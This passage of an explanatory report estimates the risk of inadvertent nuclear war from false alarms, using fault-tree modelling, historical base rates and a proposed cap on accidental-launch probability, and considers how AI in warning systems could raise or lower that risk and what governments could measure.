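| Apparent attack on Russia | Leader's time (minutes) | Average time to explain an alarm (minutes) | Chance it is still unexplained |
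|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 16 | 3.5 | 1% |
| AI halves the time to explain an alarm | 16 | 1.75 | 0.01% |
| Faster weapons halve the leader's time | 8 | 3.5 | 10% |
| Both changes | 8 | 1.75 | 1% |
| Missiles from a submarine nearby | 0 | 3.5 or 1.75 | 100% |

Faster analysis reduces the danger a hundredfold in the second row, but faster weapons cancel that entire gain in the fourth row. Faster analysis makes no difference when a leader has no time.

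Barrett and colleagues ran the full model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The median annual chance of war was 0.9 per cent and the mean about 2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of results ranged from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never launch in calm times lowered the median to 0.3 per cent.

If AI doubled or halved the risk, the change would be too small to show up within that range. The model is more useful for comparing safeguards, because the same uncertain inputs apply to each. In the model, when both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. Taking forces off alert half the time, at moments the rival could not detect, reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the authors' own organisation, warns that analysts still need to check how such measures affect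 other risks, including deliberate nuclear war.

### What AI could change in the tree

AI could move almost every important input in either direction.

| Input | Value in the model | How AI could reduce the risk | How AI could increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarms | None or two per country per year | Recognising glare and debris | Making errors that older software does not make |
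| Time to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Comparing sensors faster | Giving answers that officers cannot trace |
| Leader's decision time | 0 to about 25 minutes | Detecting launches earlier | Guiding weapons around sensors |
| Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm | Almost anything from 0 to 100% | Presenting the evidence against an attack | Making a false report look convincing |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% per year, most likely 2% | Helping leaders read a rival's intentions | Causing clashes between automated forces |

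These changes worsen or reduce existing risks, but a new risk has to be added as a new branch. Barrett and colleagues include a route in which terrorists provoke a war, and a similar one could be added for a saboteur who poisons a warning model. However, Barrett and colleagues assume that terrorists do not choose when to act, and a saboteur would have good reason to wait for a crisis.

The model handles structural changes poorly. It treats most of its inputs as unrelated, so it cannot represent one country's alert appearing to confirm the other's false alarm, or one faulty AI system misreading both kinds of sensor. It also assumes that warning systems and launch procedures have stayed much the same since about 1975. If fear of AI led China to adopt launch on warning, an analyst would have to draw another tree.

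The tree also leaves out wars that begin with a deliberate attack, and most of the inadvertent escalation that could follow from a conventional attack. It does cover a little of the risk from entanglement. In a crisis, American officers might have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, so a conventional strike or cyberattack that disabled a radar could start the same chain of events as a false alarm.

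### Why years of peace say so little

One could also try to estimate the risk of nuclear war from the number of years without one. If the annual risk is constant at r, the chance of going n years without a nuclear war is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Annual risk | Chance of 5 years without nuclear war | Chance of 50 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 36% |
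| 8% | 66% | 1.5% |

Fifty peaceful years are strong evidence against an annual risk of 8 per cent, but only weak evidence for a risk of 1 per cent over 2 per cent. Someone who initially thought 1 and 2 per cent equally likely would be only 62 per cent confident in the lower figure after those 50 years. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 290 peaceful years. If AI doubled the annual risk from 1 to 2 per cent, the next five years would probably still be peaceful.

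In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman puts the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1 per cent a year. At that rate, a child who lives to 85 has a 57 per cent chance of experiencing one. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* adds that even a very low annual risk makes nuclear war nearly certain over enough years, unless the risk declines.

Hellman gets more information from the record by studying partial failures. The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal crashes before July 2000, when a burst tyre pierced a fuel tank and started a fire. But its tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank. Investigators could have seen the danger before the crash by counting tyre failures and pierced tanks, the first two steps towards it.

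Nuclear crises are harder to count than common events such as burst tyres, so estimates of their probability may rest on very few cases. In 1999, at Pristina airport in Kosovo, a British general refused an American superior's order that might have led to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50 per cent as a first rough estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed with the order, because one of the two officers thought the risk worth taking. However, a sample of two is consistent with almost any probability.

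Hellman's 1 per cent is close to Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.9 per cent, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman's earlier work. Hellman's figure also covers every cause of nuclear war, while theirs covers only mistaken beliefs about an attack.

### A maximum probability of accidental launch

Because promises of human control leave so much out, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year. Each state could use any mix of people, old software and AI that kept the whole system within the limit.

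The idea comes from nuclear power, where by 1986 the US regulator had set a goal that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 1 million chance per year of a large radioactive release. A state would trace the possible consequences of each error. For instance, if an AI system falsely reported an incoming missile, analysts would estimate the chance that another system failed to correct the error, that operators failed to check the original data, and that a strike recommendation reached the leader.

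The proposed limit is very strict compared with current estimates. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate is 90,000 times higher than the limit, and the low end of their range is 2,000 times higher. If their model is roughly right, the United States and Russia would exceed the limit without any AI.

Nobody could confirm compliance from experience, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10 million per year would take about 30 million years without an accident. Simulation would not solve the problem either. A state with about 0.9 serious false alarms a year would meet the limit only if fewer than one in nearly 9 million ended in a launch. Demonstrating this would take about 26 million simulated alarms without a launch, more than human crews could process, though software could.

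A rival would find the result even harder to check, since it would need details of warning systems and launch procedures that every nuclear-armed state keeps secret, partly because they would help an attacker. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

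Some states may not want such a limit. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out that deterrence depends on some danger that any nuclear use will escalate. A government whose threats leave something to chance, as Schelling described, cannot also promise that an accident is almost impossible.

Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, is easier to apply. A state does not need to know the total risk of war to test whether a new warning system makes more mistakes than the one it replaces.

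### What governments could measure instead

Four measures would give earlier evidence of AI's effect than waiting for a war.

| Measure | How to collect it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Run old and new software on the same sensor data | New errors, or more or fewer familiar ones |
| Decision time | Time crews and leaders in exercises | Whether AI leaves more or less time for checking |
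| Operator overrides | Insert true and false alarms into drills | Too much or too little trust in AI |
| Alert levels | Satellite images, official statements, inspections | Structural changes in posture |

Running the two kinds of software side by side matters because the number of false alarms varies so much from year to year. Between 1977 and 1983, the number of American alarms that prompted officers to confer about a possible attack ranged from 43 to 255 a year. A government that only compared one year with the next might blame AI for a doubling it did not cause. The public cannot make even that comparison because NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues.

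Drills can detect a change in human behaviour quickly. If crews wrongly accepted 4% of false alarms with AI and 1% without it, as in the earlier invented example, 500 false-alarm drills with AI would produce about 20 mistakes, and 500 without it about five. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the software. Counting overrides alone would mislead, since a crew that rejected every warning would appear to be using independent judgement. Timings can mislead too, because extra minutes help only if someone uses them to check the warning.

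Alert levels are the easiest for outsiders to observe, though only in part. Satellites can detect mobile launchers leaving a base but not whether a submarine crew has orders to fire. Shaw and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that could let a state show, without revealing where its weapons are, that its alert level had not changed. Such proofs would not explain why a state had raised its alert level.

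RAND, a US research organisation, found that the United States appeared to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Adopting one before AI spreads further through warning and planning would provide a baseline for later measurements. Governments should measure false alarms and overrides first, because they can do so without a rival's cooperation.
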